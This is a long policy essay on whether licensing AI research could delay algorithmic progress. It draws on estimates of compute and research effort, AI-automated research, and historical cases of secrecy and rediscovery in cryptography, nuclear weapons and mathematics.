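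Half of all progress would not necessarily continue under a licence, because Barnett counted only the experiments that researchers published and left out the failures that came before them. He also left out most of the later work that showed whether an idea was useful in large models. That work can be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

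The experiments are also taking more computation. Among innovations that took a significant amount, the amount rose about 2.5-fold a year. If the trend continued, the typical innovation of 2028 would take 10²⁴ FLOP, or about four years on eight H100s. Barnett therefore thinks limits on compute might slow research more in future than they would have in the past.

But that trend comes from a period when leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and abandon unpromising ones sooner. Barnett also suggests that they might turn to ideas that need less compute to develop and are more useful for systems trained with little compute. A government that relied on chip limits would then have unlicensed researchers working on the methods that make those limits easier to evade.

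It is also unclear how far more researchers can make up for fewer chips. Cunningham and colleagues report that the one attempt to estimate this from company data was inconclusive. If researchers are a poor substitute for chips, thousands of enthusiasts with a few chips each would add little to *s*, and most of the remaining effort would be in foreign companies and government projects with large data centres. If researchers are a good substitute, the enthusiasts matter more and a licence is harder to enforce.

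### When AI systems do the research

Headcounts become less informative as AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, take over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and an Anthropic document reporting a roughly fourfold gain from one of its 2026 models. These productivity figures are people's own estimates, and Cunningham and colleagues find their sizes hard to interpret, though the upward trend is clear.

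If AI made everyone four times as productive, *s* would not change, because unlicensed researchers and the field they are compared with would both do four times as much work. It would change if unlicensed researchers had better or worse access to AI than the companies that the law stops. Once agents do most of the research, a group's effort depends mainly on how good its models are and how many chips it has to run them on, so ten people with a large data centre could outwork a thousand people without one.

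Automating AI research could make a licence either less or more effective. Scher warns that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, particularly small models that run on consumer hardware. Once AI can do the research alone, a secret project needs only compute, not rare experts who might report it. But unlicensed groups may have few chips and older models, in which case *s* would be lower than their numbers suggest. Monitoring AI systems also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A licence that covered only human researchers would not restrict automated research, because a company could dismiss most of its staff and leave its agents running.

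Automation may also change *s* over time. Better algorithms let a group run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers may find still better algorithms. In Tadepalli's model, this process can accelerate without more chips or people only if the range of research tasks AI can do grows fast enough and the cost of running it on tasks it can already do falls fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, although he cautions that this is not a probability. Cunningham and colleagues calculated in September 2026 that, for this to happen, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain was 9%, and they thought it was rising.

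An unlicensed group that met these conditions could grow from a small base to a serious rival, but it would need time. In Tadepalli's central estimate, the amount of AI research a chip can do rises about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a group with 1% of the field's chips would take about five years to match the amount of research the whole field can do today. It would probably take longer, because the whole field's work produced that rate of improvement, and a licence would have stopped most of that work.

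Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard models wrongly assume that enough researchers can make progress as fast as they like. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, and researchers need ways to divide up the work and combine their findings. When there are more agents than these methods can keep usefully busy, extra agents add almost nothing.

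An unlicensed group therefore could not make up for lost time simply by running a million agents. But if the whole field already had more agents than it could use, a law that stopped half of them would hardly slow research. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and that automation could change this. He suggests giving increasingly large teams of agents the same research problem and measuring how quickly they make progress. This experiment could also help estimate λ, for which there is little evidence.

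Agents that share a model may also produce similar ideas. Trammell observes that copies of today's models have highly correlated biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A thousand copies of one model may therefore amount to far fewer than a thousand independent researchers. If a licensed company and an unlicensed group use similar models, they may soon try the same ideas but also overlook the same ones.

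Trammell expects AI teams to eventually become more varied than human ones, because a model is much easier to alter than a brain. If he is right, whoever still had the chips to look for the overlooked ideas could find more of them.

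## How ideas spread, and what slower spread does to progress

Licensing could slow research even in laboratories that stay open, by keeping them from learning what others have found. This matters most when later discoveries build on earlier ones.

In the earlier example, ten equally good groups work through a chain of five ideas, and each group can start on an idea only once it knows the one before it. If every group hears of each discovery at once, the field finishes the chain in 2.25 years on average. If the groups share nothing, each has to find all five ideas itself, and the fastest takes about 9.8 years on average. Secrecy alone therefore delays the field by more than seven years, even though the number of researchers stays the same. A field of only two or three groups that shared everything would take about as long as the ten secretive ones.

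Secrecy does not change when somebody first finds an idea that does not build on earlier ones, because there is nothing to keep secret until then. Secrecy can still limit who uses the idea, which is the aim of containment. Real fields lie somewhere between complete sharing and none. The calculation also leaves out hints, leaks and alternative routes to the same result, all of which would shorten the 9.8 years.

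### The routes an idea takes

Suppose a laboratory finds a way to train models with a third of the usual compute. If it publishes a paper, every other group can read about the method the same day. If it also releases its code, they can skip much of the remaining work, because code records the small choices that papers leave out. Licensing could slow papers and code releases more easily than the other routes, because both are public and a regulator can identify who published them. However, American courts might treat a ban on publication as prior restraint, and a regulator could not retrieve a paper that thousands of people had already downloaded.

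Even if the laboratory publishes nothing, its staff still know the method. Someone who moves to a rival can explain it in an afternoon and warn the new employer about what failed. Anthropic's founders, for example, had worked at OpenAI before they started their company in 2021. Contracts can stop departing staff from taking documents, but they will still remember the method. California, where most of the leading American AI companies are based, generally refuses to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. A licence could therefore add a restriction, for instance by making researchers wait before they change employers. MIRI's Article IX would go some way towards this by tracking where former researchers work.

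The laboratory's products also give clues about the method. Rivals who see a price fall sharply can guess that a cheaper way of training exists and look for it, much as Moonshot returned to long chains of reasoning after OpenAI released o1. They can also train their own models on the product's answers. This practice, called distillation, transfers some of the capability without revealing how the developer achieved it. A ban on publishing would not affect either practice. To slow this kind of spread, a government would have to keep the product off the market or restrict who could use it.

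Finally, somebody may leak or steal the files. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later anyone could download it. A licence could require better security and carry prison terms for leakers, which would make leaks rarer but would not help after one had happened.

### Ideas that fit in a paragraph

Some methods spread easily because they can be described briefly, like DeepSeek's recipe for a reasoning model. Other advances consist of huge collections of cleaned data, engineering that keeps thousands of chips working together, or large numbers of training environments, which are simulated tasks that a model practises and software scores. A rival can understand all of this and still need years to build it.

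In the *AI 2040* scenario, governments try to steer companies towards advances that are hard to pass on, such as libraries of environments and methods tuned to particular chips. They worry more about a new architecture, because a secret project could adopt it as soon as someone described it.

Know-how may account for much of the progress credited to algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the efficiency gain might come from better data, as Patel and Han's small experiments also indicated. It warns, though, that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates of software progress almost tenfold. If better data does explain most of the gain, a published method helps rivals less than it seems to, and a ban on publishing methods would also achieve less. However, a thief can copy in hours a finished dataset that a company spent years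 collecting.

Some ideas help mainly at large scale, so readers also need enough chips to benefit from them. One example is the transformer. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* puts its large-scale advantage at 10- to 50-fold. Compute limits would therefore slow the spread of these ideas in practice, even if everyone were free to publish them.

### When the First World War split science

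In 1914 scientists in Britain, France and the other Allied countries lost most of their contact with scientists in Germany and its partners. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured what happened to research on both sides.

Harvard's librarians stamped journals when they arrived, so researchers could measure how long delivery took. Before the First World War, a leading German chemistry journal took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in the early 1920s it still took about 100. By then Allied scientists had begun a boycott of their former enemies, which lasted until 1926. Germany sent 70 delegates to the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1912, but none in 1920 or 1924.

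Iaria and colleagues then examined papers from 160 leading journals. After 1914, the share of references to recent research from enemy countries fell by about 85%, relative to references to research from the author's own country. Most authors probably did not know about the newer work. If they had been refusing to cite the enemy out of patriotism, references to the enemy's pre-war research should have fallen in the same way, but they did not.

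The two camps also began to study different things. Iaria and colleagues used software to score how close paper titles were in meaning. They found that papers' similarity to those from the enemy camp fell by about half a standard deviation relative to their similarity to papers from home, and did not regain its pre-war level before 1930. This counts against the futility argument, because if each side had been rediscovering what the other found, their topics should have stayed close. Military research does not seem to explain the split, because leaving out chemistry, the field most involved in making weapons, hardly changed the result. But titles indicate topics rather than findings, so the comparison could have missed some duplicated results.

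To see whether isolation reduced output, the study compared scientists who had relied on enemy research to different degrees. American biochemists had depended heavily on Germany, and 32% of their pre-war references to the most important research were to work from the other camp, compared with 6% for American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers in leading journals fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'.

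Access to the best work mattered most. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of foreign research, as measured by citations, lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3%. Isolated scientists also produced less research of the kind that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer new technical terms that later appeared in patents. Scientists with above-median productivity lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as those below the median, partly because they had been publishing more.

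The war disrupted research in many other ways, but the comparison accounts for anything that affected all American scientists equally. The result also holds after accounting for changes specific to each field within each camp, and deaths do not explain it. A harder problem is that the study counts papers and new terms, which are only rough signs of how fast a field makes important discoveries.

If discoveries fell in proportion to papers, losing access to foreign research would have the same effect as cutting the remaining effort *s* by 30%. A licence that stopped half of the search for an idea and isolated the rest this badly would reduce *s* to 0.35 instead of 0.5, and the average delay would be about 1.9 times the original wait instead of equal to it. A ban on publishing could do more damage than the war did, because wartime scientists could still read everything from their own side. But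 AI researchers would be harder to isolate than the scientists of 1917, because they have email and video calls and often change employers.

The Cold War offers less support for the idea that slower spread slows progress. Clancy describes a study by George Borjas and Kirk Doran of Soviet and American mathematicians, who worked in partial isolation for decades and specialised in different subfields. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Americans cited Soviet papers far more often, yet neither the total number of papers nor the citations to them changed much. If isolation had been holding mathematics back, reconnecting two large communities should have sped it up noticeably. One possible explanation is that university posts and journal pages were limited, so newcomers displaced other authors and the number of papers could not rise much.

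### Secret patents in the Second World War

In 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their inventions secret. The office withheld the patent while the order lasted, offered no appeal, and told inventors they could go to prison if they disclosed anything. It issued more than 11,000 orders, about one for every 25 patent applications, on subjects including radar, cryptography and synthetic rubber. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, studied how the orders affected later invention.

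The government lifted nearly all the remaining secrecy orders on 30 November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could have stayed secret for five years, and one from the spring of 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared both with patents of the same type and year that had never been secret, using later citations to measure how much other inventors built on each one. Patent examiners added most citations at the time, so a citation shows that a later invention was closely related to the earlier one, but not that its inventor had read the earlier patent.

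Among firms with no wartime research contract, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940, after adjusting for differences between ordinary patents from those years. The gap appeared in inventions from three or four years after the original and then faded. Gross calls this a "lost generation" of follow-on work. Long secrecy seems to have delayed later inventions but not permanently prevented them, so the result supports defenders of licensing who want delay more than those who want prevention.

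Firms with research contracts showed no such loss, perhaps because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with approved people, especially military suppliers. If so, the details of a licence matter a great deal, since a scheme that let approved laboratories read each other's results would keep the ideas within the group but might hardly slow those laboratories.

Secrecy also delayed commercial use at Du Pont, then the largest American chemical company. Gross took 572 new chemical terms from the titles of wartime patents and searched for them in Du Pont's product catalogues. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared there. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly. This evidence comes from one company, and other firms may have sold different products that did the same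 job.

Firms that had received many secrecy orders in a technical area were less likely to hold new patents in it as late as 1960, particularly if they were small and had no government contract. This lost research was a drawback for the wartime government, which only wanted to keep inventions from the enemy, but a regulator who wanted to slow a whole field would welcome it.

The secrecy orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross tracked 1,143 new words from the titles of wartime patents through later patents and the millions of books Google has scanned. Words from secret patents were no more common than the others until 1945, and then their use jumped. But a second inventor who tried to patent the same thing would probably have received a secrecy order too, so people may have been rediscovering secret inventions without leaving any public trace. Secrecy was also easier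 in wartime, because patent applications fell by nearly half and many potential rivals were busy with other work.

Officials were fairly good at choosing what to suppress. Secret patents later received more than 1.5 times as many citations as typical patents of the same type and year. But the officials were judging finished inventions with written descriptions, and someone reviewing a research plan would have much less information.

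### Do AI companies keep their advantages?

If methods spread quickly among AI companies, those that train models with the same compute at the same time should get similar results. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and fitted the equation

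logit(score) = β₀ + β × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), after a correction for guessing. The "period" term captures improvements that all developers shared, the "developer" term captures whatever made one company's models consistently better, and the remainder is specific to the individual model. An effect of size δ raises the logit as much as multiplying compute by 10^(δ/β). For example, β was 0.79 and the effect of the latest period was 0.69, so the progress that all developers shared was equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5.

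That is roughly a 3.5-fold gain a year, close to Ho and colleagues' older estimate. Oddly, the equation shows no further shared progress after the middle of the three periods. We would expect this if companies had begun keeping their methods secret, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that they did.

Differences between developers were much larger. Microsoft's models did as well as small developers' models that used 61 times as much compute, while DeepSeek's did as well as those that used only 2.3 times as much. Mertens and colleagues conclude that part of the efficiency gain is proprietary and that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

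Lasting differences would naturally result if ideas spread incompletely, but they could also have other causes. Microsoft trained some of its small models on text written by larger models, and the calculation excludes the compute used for those larger models. Some developers may have tuned their models to do well on tests like MMLU-Pro. The compute figures for many closed models are outsiders' estimates. The calculated advantages of OpenAI and Anthropic are about tenfold and ninefold, but they are uncertain enough that there may be no advantage at all.

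Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile still used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A company presumably knows its own methods, so most of this gap must come from different goals, specialisation or luck. The same causes could produce much of the gap between companies.

Compute accounted for most of the leading model's performance, 77% in the first period and 88% in the last, while the compute used to train the leading model rose by a factor of nearly 5,000. By this estimate, slowing the spread of methods would do little to hold back the most capable systems, but it would do more to limit how many groups could match what those systems did a year or two earlier. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a modest score fell 50-fold during the study, and company-specific and shared improvements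 contributed about equally to that fall.

Both results warrant some caution. The equation separates compute from methods, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, so some of the progress attributed to compute comes from a design that uses it well. The 50-fold fall ends with a small Nvidia model made by shrinking a larger one, and the figure leaves out the cost of training the original. The study also excluded reasoning models because it had no data on how much compute they use to answer.

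### How fast followers catch up

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) suggests that followers can catch up much faster than older estimates imply. It estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability fell, using models from 2023 to 2025. The best-fitting line through the most efficient models gives a fall of 16- to 60-fold a year, including improvements made after pretraining. Ho and colleagues' threefold figure covers 2012 to 2023 and mostly concerns pretraining.

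If algorithms become 16 to 60 times more efficient each year, the compute needed to match a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP upper limit in MIRI's own treaty would fall below the treaty's approval threshold in 13 to 20 months, instead of a little over four years.

A commenter on the forum version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* thinks this estimate is too high. Later developers may have tuned their models to the tests, and the training data may have included test questions. Later models are also more likely to be reasoning models, which use extra compute when they answer, so they may have replaced some training compute with answering compute and saved less overall than it appears.

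Even if the estimate is right, rapid catch-up does not show that methods are spreading widely. The trend line follows the most efficient model at each date, whoever made it, so two or three companies could produce all of it while everyone else fell behind. Followers also get hints and training data from the leader's products, so their current rate of catch-up is a poor guide to how fast they would advance if a licence stopped the leader.

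Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment suggest that the company expects rivals to gain from what it knows. METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. A company has commercial reasons to guard its secrets whether or not they would help rivals much. But if a short description would reveal too much, at least some of the secrets could probably be explained in a paragraph.

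### What a licence would add to company secrecy

Critics can object that a law against publishing would change little, because the leading companies already publish few of their best methods. In the chain of five ideas, such a law would make no difference to ten groups that already shared nothing. Stopping five of those groups would raise the average time from 9.8 years to about 12. If the ten had been sharing everything, however, stopping five and barring the rest from sharing would raise it from 2.25 years to about 12.

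Defenders of licensing can reply that AI research is still far from completely secret. DeepSeek and Moonshot published their work on sparse attention and reasoning models, and universities publish nearly everything. A licence would bind these groups as well as the secretive ones. It would also last longer than a company's secrecy policy, which can change whenever openness becomes good for business, and breaking it could carry heavier penalties than breaking an employment contract.

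This reply works much better for an international licence than for an American one. DeepSeek and Moonshot are Chinese, so a US law would stop American universities from publishing but would not cover some of the most useful open publications. It might also provoke more research abroad. The participant in the *AI 2040* discussion who proposed security clearances concedes that if the US kept its discoveries from other countries, they would have a reason to invest more in making their own.

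The scenario takes the opposite approach and makes all research public. The rationale is that companies have less incentive to race for a discovery they cannot keep to themselves, which might slow the search even as it speeds up the spread of whatever people find. Whether openness also makes AI safer is a separate question.

A licensing authority could create a new way for ideas to spread. Its reviewers would read plans and results from every laboratory, so they would know about more of the restricted methods than the staff of any one company. Some reviewers would eventually change jobs and could take that knowledge with them.

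## How long withheld discoveries took to be found again

Governments have sometimes kept a discovery secret while outsiders remained free to look for it. If the outsiders had no hint that it existed, the time they took to find it shows how long a law would have delayed the discovery by stopping the original discoverers. This measures the wait for a second discovery more directly than near-ties do, because no publication ended the outsiders' search early. Such cases are rare, and the best known come from cryptography and nuclear weapons.

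### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key beforehand. If every pair in a network of 1,000 people needs its own key, somebody has to deliver about 500,000 keys. Public-key cryptography removes the need to deliver secret keys. Each recipient publishes one key, which anybody can use to encode a message, but only the recipient has the key that can decode it.

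James Ellis worked at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, when the armed forces were struggling to manage their encryption keys. In *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, he recalls that everyone thought secure communication without a shared secret was obviously impossible, so nobody had reason to look for it. He changed his mind after reading a wartime Bell Telephone report, which proposed that the person receiving a call add noise to the line and then subtract it, so that an eavesdropper could not make out the speech. In bed one night, Ellis wondered whether written codes could do something similar, and within minutes he had proved that it was possible in principle.

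In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ wrote up a proof that people could send secret messages without first sharing a key, but it relied on impossibly large tables of numbers. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can encode a message with the product, but only someone who knows the two primes can decode it, and nobody knows a fast way to work out the primes from the product on an ordinary computer.

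Their colleague Malcolm Williamson then found a way for two people to agree on a key while others listen. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly choose the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3, divides 2³ by 11 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 4, divides 2⁴ by 11 and sends her the remainder, 5. Alice then divides 5³ by 11, and Bob divides 8⁴ by 11. Both get a remainder of 4, which becomes their key. An eavesdropper could easily work out the key in this example, but not if the numbers were hundreds of digits long.

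GCHQ did not disclose this work until 1997, and by then outsiders had found all of it. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way to agree on a key over an open line for a course project in autumn 1974. In his scheme, Alice sends Bob a million small puzzles with a different key hidden in each. Bob solves one and tells her which, but an eavesdropper would have to solve about half a million to find the right key. Merkle recalls that his lecturer rejected the proposal. A journal turned down his paper the next year after a reviewer complained that it was outside mainstream thinking in cryptography. The same journal eventually published it, almost three years after he submitted it.

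Whitfield Diffie of Stanford reached the general idea in May 1975, and his colleague Martin Hellman found Williamson's key exchange in May 1976 (Diffie 1988, *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography*). In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described a method that differs only superficially from Cocks's and became famous under their initials, RSA.

The general idea took nearly five years to appear outside GCHQ, from Ellis's report to Merkle's proposal. RSA took three years and four months, and the key exchange took about a year and a half.

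The last figure is the least certain. *The Growth and Development of Public Key Cryptography* (Cocks, 2008) dates Williamson's discovery to autumn 1974, but Williamson did not write it up until August 1976, three months after Hellman's breakthrough. If only the written record counts, the outsiders were first, although Williamson had described a related but clumsier method in January 1974.

The outsiders also helped one another. In his talk *The development of Public Key Cryptography*, Merkle quotes Diffie as saying that he had thought the task impossible but went back to it after a friend told him about Merkle's idea. Diffie and Hellman had seen Merkle's puzzles before they found a better way to agree on a key. Their paper *New Directions in Cryptography* then helped Rivest, Shamir and Adleman by explaining what a public-key system should do, though it called the problem "still largely open"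 and did not show that anyone had solved it.

Diffie and Hellman began circulating a description of the problem in December 1975, so the open community took at most 16 months to find RSA. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's report to Cocks's method, and several internal studies failed in that time. The open community may have been faster because more people could read about the problem, which would support the defenders' view that a ban on publication slows research, but the difference could also be luck.

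Academic researchers found some things that GCHQ had not. Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, writes that digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, did not occur to the British. Ellis acknowledges that nobody at GCHQ had anticipated another public-key method that Merkle and Hellman published, although it turned out to be weak.

### Differential cryptanalysis

In the early 1970s a team at IBM designed a code to protect bank data. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). By 1974 the team also knew of a powerful attack on such codes, now called differential cryptanalysis.

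The attacker gets a machine to encode pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then compares the results. At each stage, the machine combines part of the message with part of the secret key using an operation called XOR, written ⊕, which marks where two strings of bits differ. If *a* and *b* are the corresponding parts of two messages and *k* is the key, then

(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows the difference between the two strings without knowing the key. The code then scrambles both strings, but some input differences produce certain output differences more often than others. With enough pairs, the attacker can use these patterns to work out the key.

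Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM team, revealed this history two decades later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He explains that the team strengthened DES against the attack but kept quiet about it after talks with the US National Security Agency (NSA). Publication would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

Outsiders began to catch up in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against FEAL, a Japanese code. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir started work on the attack the same year. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1990) showed that the attack could break a version of DES with eight rounds of scrambling, half the usual number, in a few minutes on a personal computer. Partial rediscovery therefore took 14 years, and a published method took 16.

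Rediscovery took about three times as long as it did for the general idea of public-key cryptography, and a shortage of researchers does not seem to explain the delay. Coppersmith writes that many people looked for shortcuts for breaking DES after it became the standard. Public-key cryptography, by contrast, came from Diffie, Hellman and what van Oorschot, in *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society*, calls "a few souls within a small community".

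The outsiders who attacked DES knew that IBM was hiding its design rules. Many suspected a deliberate weakness, but the hidden rules actually made DES stronger. That strength may also have discouraged anyone who tried comparing pairs of messages, because the method worked poorly against DES. Even a later, improved attack needed more than 100 trillion chosen messages to break the full code, which Coppersmith considers infeasible. The preface to Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* credits FEAL, a weaker code, with prompting the first version of their attack. Outsiders may have needed such a code to see how useful the method was.

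Merkle and Diffie had a clearer question. Each wanted to know how strangers could communicate privately without meeting first, and could recognise an answer when he found one. But two cases are too few to show that this explains the difference. Even if searchers had the same fixed chance of finding each idea every year, one wait would be at least three times as long as the other about half the time.

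These gaps also reflect only the discoveries that became public. Soviet cryptographers could have found differential cryptanalysis in 1980 and kept it secret too, which would make the true gap much shorter. If the NSA found it before IBM did, the gap was longer than 16 years.

### The hydrogen bomb

Merkle and Diffie needed little equipment for their discoveries. A two-stage hydrogen bomb, which can be far more powerful than the atomic bombs of 1945, also requires nuclear materials, factories and a test site. Five countries worked out the basic idea between 1951 and 1967, and each kept it secret.

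The table separates the time each country took to find the idea from the time it took to build and test a bomb. The British, Chinese and French dates for the idea are approximate.

| Country | First atomic test | Two-stage idea | First full-scale test | Time from idea to test | Idea's lag behind the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | Spring 1951 | November 1952 | About 1½ years | – |
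| Soviet Union | August 1949 | Spring 1954 | November 1955 | About 1½ years | 3 years |
| Britain | October 1952 | 1955–56 | November 1957 | About 2 years | 4–5 years |
| China | October 1964 | Late 1965 | June 1967 | About 1½ years | 14–15 years |
| France | February 1960 | Spring 1967 | August 1968 | About 1½ years | 16 years |

British newspapers hailed a successful hydrogen-bomb test at the end of May 1957, but *Britain's thermonuclear bluff*, in the London Review of Books, disputes their accounts. The table therefore uses the November 1957 test.

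Building a hydrogen bomb took roughly the same time in every country, so the test dates differ mainly because the countries had the two-stage idea at different times. But the lags for China and France greatly overstate how long their scientists searched for it. China had no atomic bomb until 1964 and reached the two-stage idea about a year later. *Brainpower matters French H bomb* (2019) credits the idea to Yu Min in China and Michel Carayol in France. According to Billaud, who took part in the French programme, officials gave hydrogen bomb research little support until 1966. Carayol had the idea the following spring.

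A fairer comparison counts from when each government seriously committed to building a hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered work on one in January 1950, and American scientists had the idea a little over a year later. The Soviet government stepped up its programme in February 1950, and its scientists took about four years to find the idea. Britain decided to build a hydrogen bomb in 1954, and its scientists took one or two years. Once a government had an atomic bomb, capable scientists and a strong wish to succeed, it typically needed one to four years to find the idea.

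These rediscoveries weaken the hope that a licence could hold back a determined foreign government for decades, but the later countries had help. After 1952 they could learn that a hydrogen bomb was possible, and Billaud reports that a tip from a foreign source sped up the French success. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Response* dates the Soviet idea to shortly after a large American test in 1954. American decisions also affected how hard the Soviets worked on the problem. Goncharov's *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996) records that Soviet officials met to discuss their own bomb within four days of Truman's order to develop the American one.

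How much the Soviets gained from spying is still disputed. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for them, gave them detailed accounts of American research up to 1946, five years before the hydrogen bomb breakthrough. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) describes a book that accuses another spy at the Los Alamos laboratory of passing on the idea behind that breakthrough. Historians thought the evidence was sketchy but worth investigating.

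*The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) describes a disagreement between two American physicists over the value of Fuchs's information to the Soviets. Hans Bethe thought it was at best irrelevant, because the successful design was so different from the earlier ones. Edward Teller, who helped invent that design, thought it was closer to the earlier work. If Bethe was right, the Soviets had little more than the knowledge that a bomb was possible, and their three-year lag would be the time they took to rediscover the design after a hint.

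The Soviets also had a partial substitute for the two-stage bomb. In August 1953, nine months after the first American test, they tested a different type of bomb, 20 times as powerful as the one dropped on Nagasaki. American experts dismissed it because its power could not be increased the way a two-stage bomb's could, but an aircraft could carry it, unlike the 80-ton American prototype. Wellerstein and Geist think work on this bomb helped the Soviets reach the two-stage idea. Keeping that idea secret therefore gave the United States less of an advantage than the three-year lag suggests.

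### Soviet and American mathematics

The evidence so far concerns single ideas that governments cared enough about to hide or pursue. Borjas and Doran's *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* allows a broader comparison. During the Cold War, Soviet authorities opened letters to American mathematicians and required special permission to publish abroad.

Soviet and American mathematicians concentrated on different fields, though both communities were large. Borjas and Doran identified 12,224 Soviet and 29,392 American mathematicians who had published between 1970 and 1989. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers for every American paper on integral equations, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. The two communities should have covered more similar ground if so many able people were bound to find the same results.

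Some of these differences lasted for decades. Andrei Kolmogorov and his student Vladimir Arnold built fields in Moscow that had no equally strong counterpart in the United States. John Milnor and Raoul Bott developed key ideas there about the geometry of curved spaces in the 1950s. Their students and collaborators produced a body of work that Soviet mathematicians "never replicated", according to Borjas and Doran, who attribute this to the lack of a similar founder.

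The American mathematician Persi Diaconis gave a more specific example in 1990. He had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a visiting Soviet mathematician, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on such problems. Diaconis expected that the two of them could now solve it.

Other Americans seem to have found unfamiliar work too. After 1990, the share of their citations going to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Soviet papers from before 1990 also received a 40% larger share of citations than the earlier trend predicted, so Americans were not only citing new papers by recent immigrants.

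This supports the defenders of licensing, but it does not measure how long any particular theorem took to be found again. Soviet and American researchers often worked on different subjects by choice. In the Soviet Union, for example, statistics was politically dangerous because it could involve sensitive data, and computer researchers lacked equipment. Americans may also have had their own versions of some Soviet results and begun to cite both. As a better test, Clancy suggests taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and looking for American equivalents.

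The isolation was also only partial. English translations of Soviet journals had existed since 1949, but Americans often did not read them. In January 1962, NASA announced that it had discovered a new radiation belt around the Earth with a satellite launched the previous August. The Soviets had found the same belt with rockets in 1959, and a translated Soviet journal had reported it in 1960. The rediscovery took only about two years because both countries were exploring space with similar equipment, which seems to have mattered more here than access to the translated papers.

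### What the gaps have in common

| Discovery | Gap | Outside searchers | Hints | Physical bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General idea of public-key cryptography | Nearly 5 years | A handful | None known | None |
| RSA | 3 years 4 months | Few | Published description of the problem | None for finding it |
| Key exchange | About 1½ years | A handful | Merkle's puzzles | None for finding it |
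| Differential cryptanalysis | 14–16 years | Many, but nobody has counted them | Secrecy about DES; partial attack in 1988 | None |
| Two-stage bomb, Soviet Union | 3 years | One state programme | American tests; spying | Nuclear materials, factories and test sites |
| Two-stage bomb, Britain | 4–5 years | One state programme | Earlier tests | Same |
| Two-stage bomb, China | 14–15 years | One state programme | Earlier tests | Same; no atomic bomb until 1964 |
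| Two-stage bomb, France | 16 years | One state programme, with little support until 1966 | Earlier tests; foreign tip | Same |
| Work in Soviet and American mathematics | Decades in some fields | Thousands on each side | Translated papers | Few |

The gaps range from about 18 months to 16 years for single ideas, but their average isn't a reliable guide to the typical gap. We know about GCHQ's work and IBM's attack because their discoverers disclosed them, but only after outsiders had found the same things. Ellis explains that cryptographers normally reveal a secret only when they can gain nothing more by keeping it. Agencies may still hold discoveries from the 1970s that nobody else has made, and those would have the longest gaps.

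Leaving out ideas that outsiders have not yet found can considerably shorten the average recorded gap between discovery and rediscovery. Suppose outsiders take 20 years on average to find a secret idea, with a constant chance each year. After 20 years, they would still not have found 37% of such ideas. The gaps for the rest would average about eight years, so a historian who knew only about those would think rediscovery was more than twice as fast as it was.

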